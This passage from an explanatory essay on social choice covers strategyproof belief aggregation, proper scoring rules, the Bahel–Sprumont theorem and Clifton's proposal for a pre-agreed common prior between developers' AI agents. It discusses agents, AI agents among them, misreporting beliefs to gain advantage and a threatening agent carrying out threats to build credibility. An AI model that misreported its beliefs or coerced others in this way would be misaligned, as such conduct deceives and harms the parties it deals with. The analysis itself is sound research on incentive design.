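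The problem also arises with goods that the robot can divide. Suppose it divides juice, with the logarithmic utilities from the earlier example. If both are honest, Alice gets 90% of the juice if the observed colour is red and 10% if it is green. If only Bob is honest, her best report is about a 63% chance of red, which gives her 86% of the juice if the colour is red and 29% if it is green. In a large group where Alice has only a tiny share of the weight, her best report is close to the truth, because her report has almost no effect on the total weight and lying does little to protect her share.

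MIRI's post about Critch's rule lists misreporting as an open problem. The method for learning agents' beliefs and goals would have to reward honesty or withstand attempts to game it.

### Rules that make honesty safe

One way to get an honest forecast from one person is to pay them using a proper scoring rule. The payment depends on what happens, and its expected value is highest if the person reports their true forecast. But the rule doesn't specify how a group should use the forecast.

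In *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2017) consider rules that choose an act based on the beliefs and utilities every agent reports. They require that honesty be each agent's best policy whatever the others report, and that the rule never pick an outcome in any state if everyone would prefer another. With at least three outcomes and no payments, they find every deterministic rule that meets both requirements.

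All these rules give each state to one agent and choose that agent's favourite outcome there. Who gets which state can depend on the agents' beliefs, but not on how strong their preferences are. The rules use beliefs in two basic ways. In the first, one agent chooses the event they consider most likely from a fixed menu, and another agent gets the remaining states. In the second, two agents start with one event each and swap if both say they consider the other's event more likely. More complicated rules combine these two methods across different parts of the state space.

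The swap works well for the original cake bet. Suppose the rule initially gives Alice the green cake and Bob the red one. She thinks red is more likely and he thinks green is, so they swap. Both then expect 27, and neither can gain by lying.

But the rule can never halve the cake. If both think red is 60% likely, Bob refuses to swap. Alice then expects 0.4 × 30 = 12 and Bob expects 0.6 × 30 = 18, although half the cake would be worth 20 to each of them. If Alice thinks red is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely, they swap, but each still expects only 18. In an example from Bahel and Sprumont, the rule can't choose a compromise worth 0.99 to both agents, even though each agent's favourite outcome is worth 1 to that agent and 0 to the other.

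For this reason, of these rules, only a dictatorship is always Pareto optimal by the agents' own beliefs. The theorem doesn't rule out better results if the designer allows payments, or requires honesty to be best only when the others are also honest.

### Fixing a common prior in advance

Another option is not to ask for the agents' beliefs. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on how their AI agents will form a common prior in high-stakes encounters. They would choose a loss function, which measures how badly a probability fits the data both sides have observed, and the agents would use the probability with the lowest loss. Averaging the agents' reports instead might fail because the target has an incentive to sound sceptical.

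For example, suppose both sides know of ten similar cases, and in three of them the threatener had really committed to the threat. If they use squared error, they choose the $p$ that minimises

$$3(1-p)^2 + 7p^2,$$

which is 0.3. This is above the 0.2 at which the target in the earlier example gives in, so a committed threatener makes the threat and the target pays. If only one of the ten threateners had been committed, $p$ would be 0.1 and the threatener would stay quiet. Either way, it never has to carry out the threat.

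However, the choice of loss function can decide who wins. If the developers used absolute error instead, they would minimise $3(1-p) + 7p$ in the first case. This gives $p = 0$, so the target would refuse and no threat would follow. A developer who expects its agent to receive threats would therefore argue for absolute error, and one who expects its agent to make them would argue for squared error. The two sides could also argue about which past cases count as similar. If there are no such cases, the loss function doesn't determine a probability. A threatener might also carry out some threats to improve its record.

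The agents also have to act on the common prior. Suppose the agreed value is 0.3, but the target privately thinks there is only a 5% chance that the threatener is committed. If the target acts on its own belief, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. Each developer therefore needs some assurance that the other's agent will use the agreed number. Clifton also leaves open how agents should decide whether an encounter calls for a common prior. A threatener that thinks a disastrous misunderstanding is likely enough might prefer to use a common prior.

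A common prior based on the bakery's past cakes would remove any reason for Alice and Bob to lie about the colour, but it would also remove the bet. With equal weights and a shared belief, the robot halves every cake, so each of them gets 20, the same as if both had lied.
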